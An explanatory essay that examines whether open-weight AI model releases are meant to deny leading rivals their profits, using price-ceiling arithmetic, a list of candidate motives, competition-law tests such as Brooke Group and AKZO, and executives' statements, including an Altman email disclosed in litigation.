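# How to tell whether an open AI release is meant to deny rivals their profits

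## What an open AI release gives away and why its motives are disputed

Most of the leading developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep their best models on their own servers and charge people to use them. Other companies publish their models for anyone to download free of charge. Training such a model is expensive, and publishing it gives it to competitors too, so observers have long argued about why companies do it. Some suspect that companies trailing the leaders publish their models to stop the leaders from charging high prices. But publishing would also make sense if a company wanted to attract researchers, sincerely believed in openness, or planned to make money another way.

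### What others can do with published weights

A language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the model predicts text well, and that they hold much of what the model has learned. ChatGPT customers can send questions to the model but never receive a copy of its weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer for anything.

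"Open weights" means that the developer has published these trained parameters for download. The training data and code usually stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include data and code, such as the OLMo models he helped build. A rival that downloads open weights therefore gets a finished model, but usually not the data and code for training its successor.

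The finished model is still valuable. A hospital can run it on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A software firm can fine-tune it (train it further) on the firm's own data. A cloud company can sell access to it, competing directly with the developer. The licence determines which of these uses are legal. According to Lambert, the common MIT and Apache licences permit all of them, while some custom licences require large hosting companies to reach an agreement with the developer first. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

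In late 2026 the most prominent open releasers are Chinese: Alibaba with its Qwen models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu with GLM. Chinese models hold most of the top places by popularity on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to a Chinese news report on the site's own survey (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告*, 2026). The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). American releasers include the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Thinking Machines, Meta, and, since 1 December, Amazon with a model named Ergo. Google and OpenAI publish smaller models and keep their strongest ones closed. Both signed a July industry letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*,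 2026).

Most companies that publish their best models are laggards, meaning that their best model trails the frontier, the capability level of the strongest models available at the time, though not by much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of each leading open model. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, since the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

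### How a free model limits a leader's price

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) lists three main ways that closed models earn money: fees from software developers for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, subscriptions from consumers, and charges for adapting the model to a client's data. A company that publishes its weights can still sell all three. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and paid access to Kimi K3 after other companies began to host it. But Moonshot loses exclusivity. Any host with enough machines can offer the same model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Mozilla estimated that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI usage but only 4% of revenue. Some of that gap may come from the kind of work people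 give to open models, so it is only a rough guide to the revenue a developer gives up.

A leader with a closed model can charge far more than its costs. Suppose a million tokens from its model are worth $40 to a customer and no other model can do the job, so the leader can charge up to $40. Running the model costs $5, and another $5 covers a share of the training bill, including a normal return for investors. The remaining $30 is rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow. The leader earns it because few others have an equally good model.

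Now a laggard publishes a slightly weaker model. The same job done with it is worth $30 to the customer, and since many companies can host it, its price falls to the $5 that it costs to run. The customer comes out $25 ahead with the open model and will pay the leader only if the leader's offer is at least as good. That puts a ceiling on the leader's price:

highest price = price of the open model + extra value of the leader's model = $5 + $10 = $15

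The leader's rent drops from $30 to $5. If the next open model does work worth $35, the ceiling falls to $10 and the rent falls to zero. If it does work worth $38, the ceiling falls to $7 and the leader no longer recovers its training costs. Customers keep the money the leader loses, and the laggard gets none of it.

The price ceiling that an open model sets varies with the task, because the extra value of the better model does. In announcing Ergo, Amazon (2026) reported that the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the software engineering test DeepSWE, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Claude scored 72.6. Customers with work like that in DeepSWE have little reason to pay extra for the closed model, but the open model hardly limits what Anthropic can charge for very long tasks. List prices are consistent with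 this. 凤凰网 gives $4.40 per million output tokens for the open GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, although GLM-5.2 came out ahead in one test of web-page design. A difference that large can last only if many customers need what the more expensive model adds or have some other reason to avoid the cheaper one.

A company can also try to reduce a leader's excess profits without publishing anything. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta priced its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that other laboratories' pricing had "very high margins". However, a price cut can be temporary, unlike published weights, which stay in circulation.

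An open release lowers the most that the leading company can charge, whatever the trailing company's motive for releasing it. A model published purely to impress researchers would cut the leader's profits as much as the same model published to cut them. A fall in the leader's prices after an open release is therefore poor evidence of intent, and any argument about intent has to consider what else the releaser stood to gain.

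### Six candidate motives and two circumstances

Observers have proposed six motives, and each pays off differently.

- Rent denial, or spoiler intent: the company releases the model because rivals will then earn less. It pays off if poorer rivals have less to spend on pulling further ahead or on entering the company's own markets.
- Recruiting: good researchers want to publish their work, so a company that lets them do so can hire and keep people it would otherwise lose.
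- Research reputation: outsiders can test the model and build on it, which wins a little-known developer the kind of standing that attracts investors and partners.
- Belief in openness: the people in charge think that wide access serves science, freedom or a fair spread of power, so for them the release is its own reward.
- Regulatory positioning: the release earns legal exemptions, political favour or a stronger voice in rule-making, any of which makes later business easier.
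- Ecosystem capture: developers build on the model and later bring the company revenue or influence, for instance by buying its other services.

A company can have several of these motives at once. When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay. Fortune (2026) reported that he argued a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, presented Meta's models as an answer to Chinese ones, and urged Washington to support American efforts. A reader can find belief in openness, regulatory positioning, and criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic in the essay.

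Two circumstances reduce what a company loses by releasing a model, so even a weak motive can be enough. They are not quite motives themselves, since neither is something the company hopes to gain.

One possible motive for an open release is a shortage of computing power. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company short of capacity gives up little by letting others host its model, since it could not have served those customers anyway. Chan told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have invested in. He added that American export controls on advanced chips make the strategy more attractive to Chinese laboratories but do not fully explain it.

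A low training cost also makes it easier to give models away. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said at a conference in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon published Ergo a year later. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, which quotes Garman, describes open-weight models as costly to develop and often without an obvious way to pay for themselves. Strictly speaking, money already spent on training should not affect what a company does with a finished model, and only the sales it would forgo should count. Training cost matters more for future models, because a developer that trains cheaply can keep giving models away for longer, even if the benefits are modest.

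### Two names for the commercial motives

The best-known commercial explanation comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his website, Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, as they do cars and petrol, and when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", meaning that they try to create so much competition in the complement that its price falls towards cost. He argued that IBM paid for open-source software because IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and clients who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants.

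The rule also applies to companies that sell chips or cloud computing, because every copy of a free model has to run on somebody's hardware. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each posted more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and tuned many of them to their own chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on an earlier Hugging Face survey. Ergo fits the rule too, because although anyone may download it, Amazon also sells access through its cloud. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a preview version on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with somewhat over 400 for the standard service. Of the six motives, this belongs under ecosystem capture. It differs from rent denial because, although the leaders may lose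 money as a result, Amazon would profit from the release even if they did not.

Spolsky was less sure of his explanation than many who repeat it. He conceded that Netscape's managers, who published the code of their web browser, had perhaps just gone along with their programmers. He also described an exception to the rule, Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware yet promoted the Java programming language. Java let the same program run on anybody's machine, which made Sun's own products easier to replace. Spolsky thought Sun acted out of "anger rather than self-interest", and that the anger was directed at Microsoft. If he was right, Sun came close to rent denial at its own expense. The two cases show that fitting a release to a company's commercial interest yields a plausible story, which may or may not be the reason the company acted.

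*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) uses a newer and broader label, "strategic market openness". It covers companies that give away old or small models to draw users to paid ones, and companies that want their technology to become the industry standard. One example is TensorFlow, free software from Google that worked especially well with the specialised chips in Google's cloud. Foster also applies the term to non-commercial goals, including those behind Falcon, a model from a publicly supported institute in the United Arab Emirates. This breadth is useful for surveying the field but less useful for deciding between motives, because it is hard to think of a release that the term would exclude.

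Jamison and Yu tried to measure the commercial case for openness by fitting an economic model of developers' choices to data from Hugging Face. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to long-run gains, as outside developers use and adapt the AI model, the company learns from them, and its next model improves. This is the best quantitative support for ecosystem capture among these works. However, the calculation divides the gains only into immediate returns and long-run value, so if some companies acted from conviction or to hurt a rival, the estimate could wrongly attribute their behaviour to long-run value.

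### Why the motive matters

Any of the six motives can lead a laggard to release its models today, but some may no longer do so once it catches up. A company that published models to deny rents to the leaders would have its own rents to protect at the frontier, so its reason for publishing would weaken or vanish. A chipmaker would still sell more chips when models are free. Someone who believes in openness has no reason to stop, except perhaps the growing cost of acting on the belief. A company that published because it lacked servers could stop once it had enough. Jamison and Yu cite empirical work by Habibi from 2025 which suggests that the incentive to release declines as a model's quality nears the frontier. A customer who has built a business on one company's free models needs to know whether that company's incentive would decline too.

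## Define rent denial so that evidence could count against it

A claim of rent denial cannot be tested if it fits whatever happens to the leading companies' prices. Almost any open release can look like an attack on the leaders. If their prices fall afterwards, an observer can say the attack worked, and if their prices hold, the observer can say it failed or needs more time. To make the claim testable, the observer has to say what the company would have done if it had nothing to gain from hurting its rivals, and then look for evidence about that.

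### Price cuts and share falls that prove no motive

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its range, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The model was three weeks old. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* suggested that low-cost Chinese providers were probably part of the reason.

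OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead attributes the price cut to efficiency. It quantifies two gains, apparently for the larger model Sol: serving costs fell by 20%, and token generation became over 15% more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and compounded, its running costs would fall by only about 30% (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). That would justify cutting a price of $1 to 70 cents, but OpenAI cut it to 20 cents. The rest of the cut must come from savings that OpenAI did not quantify, a launch price well above cost, or competition.

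Some of that competition came from another closed developer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too. *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to win customers from Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) did say that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on both companies. But OpenAI did not change the price of Sol, even though output from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored not far below Sol, cost half as much.

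Open models put more pressure on the low-priced end of the market. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within one point of Luna and cost 60% less per task even after the cut. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half the input price and less than half the output price. The company again credited efficiency for the lower prices (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*).

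Open models probably contributed to these cuts, though outsiders can't say how much. Even if open models were the only cause, an observer wouldn't know why DeepSeek published V4 Flash, because DeepSeek could have put much the same pressure on OpenAI by selling a closed model just as cheaply.

People also often cite Nvidia's share price as evidence of rent denial, although Nvidia earns its money from chips and DeepSeek used chips rather than selling them. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, close to $600 billion. NBC DFW called this the biggest drop ever for an American company and attributed it to worries about competition from DeepSeek.

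*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a more convincing account. DeepSeek had reported that the computing to train R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were about $170 million. If good models cost that little, the world would need fewer chips than investors had assumed. The shares of model developers moved much less: between 24 and 27 January, Alphabet fell 4.2%, Microsoft fell 2.1% and Meta rose 1.9%. The low cost alarmed investors, and a closed model with the same reported cost would have alarmed them too. Their alarm was also wrong, or at least premature. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

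Taboga's figures for Kimi K3 show the problem with inferring a developer's intentions from which companies lost value. When Moonshot released the model in July 2026, the largest falls in his comparison were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu (down 35.1%) and MiniMax (down 17.1%). Futures contracts linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed on a stock exchange, fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Inferring intent from these losses would make Zhipu, which also publishes open weights, Moonshot's target. Taboga does not attribute any of these movements to the releases, because company earnings and, in July 2026, a war were moving prices on the same days.

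### Would the release still pay if the rival lost nothing?

Rent denial is easy to confuse with cheapening a complement, the strategy Spolsky described, because the leaders lose money either way. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) call the first undermining the opponent's business model and the second an "infrastructure play". They think China is doing both. Their example of the second is Alibaba, whose cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025. They attribute a significant part of that growth to developers who build on the free Qwen models and pay Alibaba for the servers.

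To separate the two motives, suppose an insurer repaid OpenAI and Anthropic every dollar that a free Qwen model cost them. Alibaba would still gain, because developers would still rent its servers to run the model. A company that published only to make its rivals poorer would gain nothing, because the insurer would cover their losses. If a company would have published even with the insurer in place, rent denial did not decide the matter, however much its rivals lost.

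The same test settles a few awkward cases. When a customer leaves OpenAI for Alibaba, Alibaba gains a customer whether or not anybody compensates OpenAI, so this is ordinary competition and belongs under ecosystem capture. Pleasure at a competitor's troubles would count as denial, because the insurer's compensation to the competitor would spoil it.

Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows which facts matter. Revenue that Alibaba earns from Qwen's users counts against the claim that Alibaba needed its rivals to suffer. The size of OpenAI's losses isn't evidence either way until someone shows how much Alibaba gained from them.

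### The decision as a sum

A company that weighs an open release is comparing what it gains with the sales it gives up. With the six motives from before, it should release the weights if:

talent + reputation + ecosystem + regulatory gain + value placed on openness + gain from rivals' losses > forgone sales

All the terms need the same unit. Belief in openness has no market price, but it can be measured by the amount of sales the people in charge would give up for it. Each term should also count only what the company gains from publishing the model beyond what it would gain from the best alternative use. If a low price on a closed model, like Meta's for Muse Spark 1.1, would do most of the damage to rivals, only the extra damage from an open release belongs in the sum.

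Suppose a company would gain 145 by publishing its model: 30 in talent, 10 in reputation, 60 from the ecosystem, 5 from regulators, 0 from belief in openness and 40 from rivals' losses. It would forgo sales of 120, so it releases the model for a net gain of 25. Removing the motives one at a time shows which were decisive.

| Motive | Gain | Total without it | Release if forgone sales are 120? | Release if forgone sales are 80? |
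|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 30 | 115 | No | Yes |
| Research reputation | 10 | 135 | Yes | Yes |
| Ecosystem capture | 60 | 85 | No | Yes |
| Regulatory positioning | 5 | 140 | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in openness | 0 | 145 | Yes | Yes |
| Rent denial | 40 | 105 | No | Yes |

With forgone sales of 120, rent denial, ecosystem capture and recruiting are each decisive, because the company would have kept the weights if any one of them had been missing. With forgone sales of 80, the release is overdetermined, because the company would go ahead no matter which single motive was removed. A motive is decisive when it is worth at least as much as the surplus, which is 25 in the first case and 65 in the second.

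In the first case, proof of another motive does not disprove rent denial, though people who argue about motives often assume it does. One researcher could show that the company needed the release for recruiting, another could show that it needed its rivals to lose money, and both could be right. Evidence that the surplus is large does count against rent denial as a decisive motive, whether the other gains are bigger than they looked or the company had few sales to lose. So does evidence that rivals' losses were worth little to the company.

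In the second case, no single motive is decisive at 80, but if rent denial and recruiting both disappeared, the total would drop to 75 and the company would keep its weights private. An overdetermined release can therefore still depend on rent denial in combination with another motive. Evidence that a release would have happened without rent denial also doesn't show that nobody in the company wanted to hurt OpenAI.

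The sum is cruder than any real decision. Its terms affect one another, since a good reputation helps with hiring, and managers rarely put numbers on any of them. It is mainly useful for making a claim specific. "They did it to hurt OpenAI" can mean that the term for rivals' losses was above zero, that it was the largest term, or that the company would not have published without it. In the first case of the example, the term was above zero and the company would not have published without it, but it was not the largest term.

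### What a rival's loss is worth, and who collects it

The term for rivals' losses needs its own explanation, because a laggard does not receive the money that OpenAI fails to earn. The laggard benefits only if something else happens later.

One possibility is that rent denial helps a laggard by shrinking the leaders' research budgets. As Kotasthane and colleagues describe it, lower revenue leaves the leaders less to spend on their next model, which narrows the capability gap that justifies their high prices. The laggard could then catch up more easily, and its own paid services would be worth more by comparison.

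The weakest step in the argument is from lower revenue to less research. Leaders also pay for training with investors' money, so lower revenue hurts them mostly by making investors doubt future profits. That could still matter a good deal. RedMonk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep growing very fast at profitable prices to justify valuations near $1 trillion. But cheaper competitors have not visibly left them short of money. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Their share fell from 64% to 23% because the use of other models grew even faster. These figures count tokens, and revenue per token may have dropped, so they don't rule out some loss of revenue. Leaders can also respond by speeding up. Within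 days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it.

The other possibility concerns companies that use AI in their own products, such as a social network or an online shop. If one developer pulled far ahead, they would have to buy from it at whatever price it set, or watch their competitors do so. A company with a decent model of its own is safe for now and can stay safe without publishing anything. Publishing adds protection only if it keeps the leader from pulling far ahead, for instance by leaving it with less money for research. If the protection comes from outside developers who improve the published model, that protection would remain even with the insurer's payments and is a form of ecosystem capture.

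Both gains suffer from a free-rider problem, which is probably the best argument against rent denial as a common motive. Suppose five laggards would each gain 40 from weaker leaders, and that weakening the leaders requires one laggard to publish its model and forgo 120 in sales. Together the laggards would gain 200, which is more than the 120 lost, but the one that publishes would bear the whole loss and gain only 40. The other four would gain 40 each without losing any sales, so each laggard would prefer that another one publish.

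The US Supreme Court worked through the same arithmetic for cigarettes in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The manufacturer Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling cheap cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, which would protect the whole industry's profits on expensive brands. Brown & Williamson had 11–12% of the market. For every $1 it spent on the scheme, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit for Brown & Williamson to recover that dollar, because the other $8 would go to competitors that had risked nothing.

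Rent denial can motivate a release despite the free-rider problem. A laggard with very few sales to lose might publish for a gain of 40, or even 10. A very large company might collect most of the benefit itself, and a government could count the benefit to all its companies. As in the invented example, a gain too small to justify a release alone can still decide the matter when other benefits cover most of the cost. The free-rider objection therefore counts heavily against a claim that rent denial was the only motive and much less against a claim that it was one of several decisive ones.

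It also yields the prediction that a company trying to deny rents has a reason to publish only if its model is better or cheaper to run than the open models already available, or suited to different tasks. Once somebody has published a good model, a second open model of the same quality hardly lowers the leaders' prices any further. In the earlier example, another free model worth $30 to the customer would leave the leader's highest price at $15. Recruiting, reputation and ecosystem capture could still be reasons to publish a similar model, because another company's release does not bring a laggard any researchers or customers. When a developer publishes a near-copy of a model that is already free, the release is therefore evidence against rent denial.

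### Tests from competition law

Courts have argued for decades about predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out or discipline a competitor and plans to earn the money back later with high prices. They face the same difficulty as an observer of open releases, because honest competition also produces low prices. But courts ask whether a company, usually a dominant one, has harmed competition. Laggards are seldom dominant, and a motive can be real without being illegal. The reasoning behind the courts' tests is still useful here.

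In 1975 the law professors Areeda and Turner proposed comparing price with cost. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, their rule for companies with monopoly power treats a price as unlawful if it is below average variable cost and lawful otherwise. Average variable cost includes costs that change with output, such as materials, but not fixed costs, such as a factory. Training a published model is a fixed cost, and each extra download costs the developer almost nothing, so a price of zero roughly equals average variable cost and passes the test. If the test also counted the cost of training, spread over the downloads, every free model would fail, including a university's. Either way, nearly all open releases get the same result, so the test cannot distinguish them by motive.

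Lawyers use two other tests that come closer. Under the profit-sacrifice test, a court looks for profit that the company gave up and could expect to recover only by weakening competitors. Under the "no economic sense" test, the court considers whether the conduct would have been good business even if it did not weaken competition.

The first half of the profit-sacrifice test flags too many releases. Our invented company gives up 120 in sales whether it hopes for better researchers or poorer rivals, so we can't infer its purpose from the sacrifice alone. The "no economic sense" test is better. In our example, it removes the 40 for rivals' losses, which leaves benefits of 105. That is less than the 120 in forgone sales, so the release makes no economic sense without the damage to rivals. If forgone sales were 80, the release would make sense even without that damage. Applying this test is the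 same as checking whether rent denial is decisive.

To serve as a test of motive, it must also count the value that a company's leaders place on openness, even though that value is the hardest term to measure and the easiest for a company to exaggerate. Suppose a founder would give up 130 in sales for the sake of openness and expects no other benefit. If the release means forgoing 120, the founder considers it worthwhile, but it makes no economic sense, with or without damage to rivals. An observer who counted only money would see a sacrifice with no commercial reward and might suspect an attack.

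American courts also require a prospect of recoupment, meaning that the company could expect to earn back its losses. Liggett lost its case on this point. The U.S. Supreme Court said a jury could reasonably have found that Brown & Williamson intended the scheme and sold below cost for about 18 months, but that the company had no realistic prospect of raising the price of cheap cigarettes later. In the five years after Brown & Williamson entered that part of the market, the share of cheap cigarettes grew from 4% to more than 15%, about twice as fast as before. The Court added that even "pure malice" towards a competitor is not enough to break the antitrust laws.

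A company could try to deny rivals their profits out of malice alone, with no plan to recoup what it spends. If Spolsky was right that Sun Microsystems promoted Java out of anger at Microsoft, Sun did exactly that. A company that is behind might also be content to survive and never expect to charge monopoly prices. The lack of a way to recoup the money therefore doesn't disprove rent denial, but does make it less likely, because companies that spend large sums usually expect a return. Anyone who alleges rent denial should be able to say how, and roughly when, the company would get its money back.

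European judges gave more weight to intent. In *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), heard by the Court of Justice of the European Communities, the accused was a Dutch chemical group with about half the European market for organic peroxides, which are used to make plastics and bleach flour. When ECS, a small British company, began selling to AKZO's plastics customers, AKZO responded by offering ECS's customers flour additives at very low prices.

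The court held that a dominant company acts abusively if it tries to eliminate a competitor by charging less than average variable cost, because it loses money on every sale and has no other reason to charge so little. Prices between that level and total cost are abusive only if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Most of AKZO's prices fell in this range. In 1981, for example, it offered one additive at £517.90 a tonne, when its variable cost was £298.30 and its total cost was £557.90. The judges therefore looked in the documents for evidence of a plan.

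The documents were unusually good evidence. ECS had records of two meetings in 1979 at which AKZO threatened to cut its prices below cost unless ECS stopped selling to the plastics industry. One of AKZO's officers described the threat in a sworn statement. A manager's note from the same month contained a detailed plan, with figures, for taking ECS's customers by selling at a loss. Few observers of AI companies will ever see documents like these. Public remarks about competitors are much weaker evidence, because the speakers know that customers, recruits and governments are listening.

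One of the court's arguments works without a confession. A note by one of AKZO's representatives showed that the company had offered one customer a price well below what ECS was charging. A seller that just wanted the order would have undercut ECS by only as much as necessary. Similarly, if a company openly releases far more than its other aims require, rent denial is one possible explanation for the excess. For example, a laboratory that only wanted to impress researchers could publish a detailed paper and a small model. The argument is less able to rule out ecosystem capture, because a company that wants its model used everywhere also has a good reason to give away a lot.

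### When free software met the recoupment test

Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system in competition with Linux, which is free. He sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell, arguing that they had conspired to destroy competition by offering Linux at a price nobody could beat. A federal appeals court rejected the claim.

Judge Easterbrook (2006), in *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business*, described predatory pricing in three stages: prices are low, producers that cannot make a profit leave, and the survivor then charges monopoly prices. He thought the last stage was impossible for Linux because of its licence, the GNU General Public License. Anyone may change the software and pass it on, but only under the same terms, so no one can charge for a later version and the price would stay at zero permanently. Easterbrook also noted that another copy of a program costs nothing to make, which makes zero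 the efficient price. He added that people are willing to pay for better software even when a free substitute exists. For example, Microsoft Office had many more users than the free Open Office.

Only part of this reasoning applies to AI models. A published model stays available, but the common open-weight licences do not require the developer to publish its next model, and some developers have become more restrictive. RedMonk cites Meta, which followed its open Llama models with the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 under a stricter licence than K2.

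An old free model also limits prices less as newer models appear. Suppose that two years later the old model is worth $30 for some job and the best new model is worth $100. If running the old model still costs $5, the developer of the new one can charge up to $75 ($5 plus the extra $70). Easterbrook considered that free software might stagnate, and he expected commercial products to take its place. That was reassuring for Linux, where somebody else would sell the commercial products, but in AI the closed product could come from the same company that gave away the old model. The company could publish while it trails, let the leaders weaken, and then close its next version and charge for it. His argument that the price must stay low therefore applies to the current model and gives buyers little assurance about its successor.

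Even so, a laggard with this plan would be unlikely to succeed. The leaders would have to weaken badly, and every other company with a comparable open model would have to stop publishing at about the right time. Newcomers would also have to stay out. Volunteers like those who built Linux would not be enough to enter the market, since Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, but many large companies could afford that. A company that closed its models after catching up would more likely earn a modest premium for a while than a monopoly profit. That might be enough to motivate rent denial if the company had given up few sales in the first place.

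### Is it dumping?

Some American commentators accuse China of "dumping" cheap open models on the United States in the hope of driving American laboratories out of business, an accusation that Shao and Graylin report and reject. In trade law, dumping normally means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home. Producers can do this when they earn high profits in a protected home market and use them to undercut foreign competitors.

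The accusation fails on that definition, because companies in Shanghai and Chicago can both download the same Kimi or Qwen weights for free. RedMonk similarly argues that the word suits open-weight models no better than it suits open-source software.

The accusers can reply that trade authorities may set aside home prices that are themselves below cost and compare the export price with the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. By that standard a free model looks dumped everywhere. But the result depends on whether one counts the training run as a cost, which is the same difficulty that Areeda and Turner's rule has. If one does, Google's free Gemma models and Nvidia's free Nemotron models are dumped on China as well. The complaint that Chinese developers receive unfair subsidies is separate and has its own rules.

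The zero price in China is also evidence about motive. Kotasthane and colleagues describe a domestic price war in which hundreds of well-funded developers pushed prices towards zero and publishing models became the normal way to survive. By early 2026 Chinese regulators had registered 820 large language models. If that account is right, many of these companies would have had to give their models away even if OpenAI and Anthropic had not existed. They may still have wanted to hurt a competitor, but most likely another Chinese company.

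Moonshot's own prices do not look like an attempt to undersell American rivals either. Taboga lists $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 at its release, compared with $6 for Grok 4.5, a closed American model that scored slightly lower. But publishing the weights allowed other hosts to charge less than Moonshot, so the leaders could still lose business to Kimi K3. Moonshot could lose business to those hosts too, and anyone who alleges rent denial has to explain why the release was still worthwhile for Moonshot.

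## Weigh what companies and founders have said

Internal documents as revealing as AKZO's are rare, but a lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's private messages public. Other sources include remarks to investors, long interviews with Chinese founders, and essays by Mark Zuckerberg. Together, the speakers cite nearly every motive on the list. How much to believe each speaker depends on their audience and what they wanted from it.

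### Rank statements by their audience

It is reasonable to give more weight to statements higher in this table.

| Kind of statement | Who is listening | What the audience rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages disclosed in court | Colleagues and directors | A good case for the writer's own proposal |
| Filings and remarks to investors that carry legal liability | Shareholders and regulators | A believable route from the release to revenue |
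| Interviews given before the speaker had a stake | Journalists, peers and possible recruits | Frankness and bold opinions |
| Public essays | Customers, recruits and politicians | Principles and public benefit |

People who write to colleagues about a decision seldom expect strangers to read the message, and the colleagues usually know enough to notice a made-up reason. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, which discourages false statements, but the company can still leave out an embarrassing motive. An interviewer can't punish a founder for a false answer, but a founder who hasn't released anything yet has no release to defend. Someone writing a public essay chooses the subject and timing, and risks little by claiming a noble motive.

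Some statements deserve more weight than their place in the table suggests. An admission that could annoy customers or investors is more believable than a flattering explanation. A reason recorded before the decision is also stronger evidence than one given afterwards, because people tend to make their past choices sound more orderly than they were.

### Altman's plan to discourage newcomers

On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board about open source. A passage from the email came out in Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published it. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission. KQED reported that a federal court ruled against him.

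Altman wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts "to get funded".

Few executives have described a free model so plainly as a way to hurt competitors. But OpenAI was a leader, and Altman was trying to protect its position, whereas a laggard that practises rent denial wants to lower the price of the leader's best model. Altman wanted to reduce what a newcomer could expect to earn from a much weaker model, so that investors would not fund its next attempt. OpenAI could then keep charging for its better models.

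OpenAI would not have given up much, because the model that Altman proposed to give away was far behind the one he was preparing to sell. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a draft book chapter from the court exhibits which says that Altman had shown GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders that August. His email is evidence that at least one developer saw open releases as a way to weaken competitors, which makes it more plausible that others do, though it isn't evidence that any lagging developer has published a model for that reason.

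Other messages suggest that Altman meant what he wrote about funding. In the same month, OpenAI's leaders were discussing Inflection, a rival lab co-founded by Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was planning to raise this with a possible investor the next day. If OpenAI's leaders were trying to restrict competitors' funding in this way, they could easily have had the same aim when they discussed an open release.

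His colleagues had different views of open source. In text messages from 2022 that Heath reproduces, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was treating it as a side show and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers, which is ecosystem capture. She also mentioned keeping OpenAI's lead and "reducing competition". But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar one, writing that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

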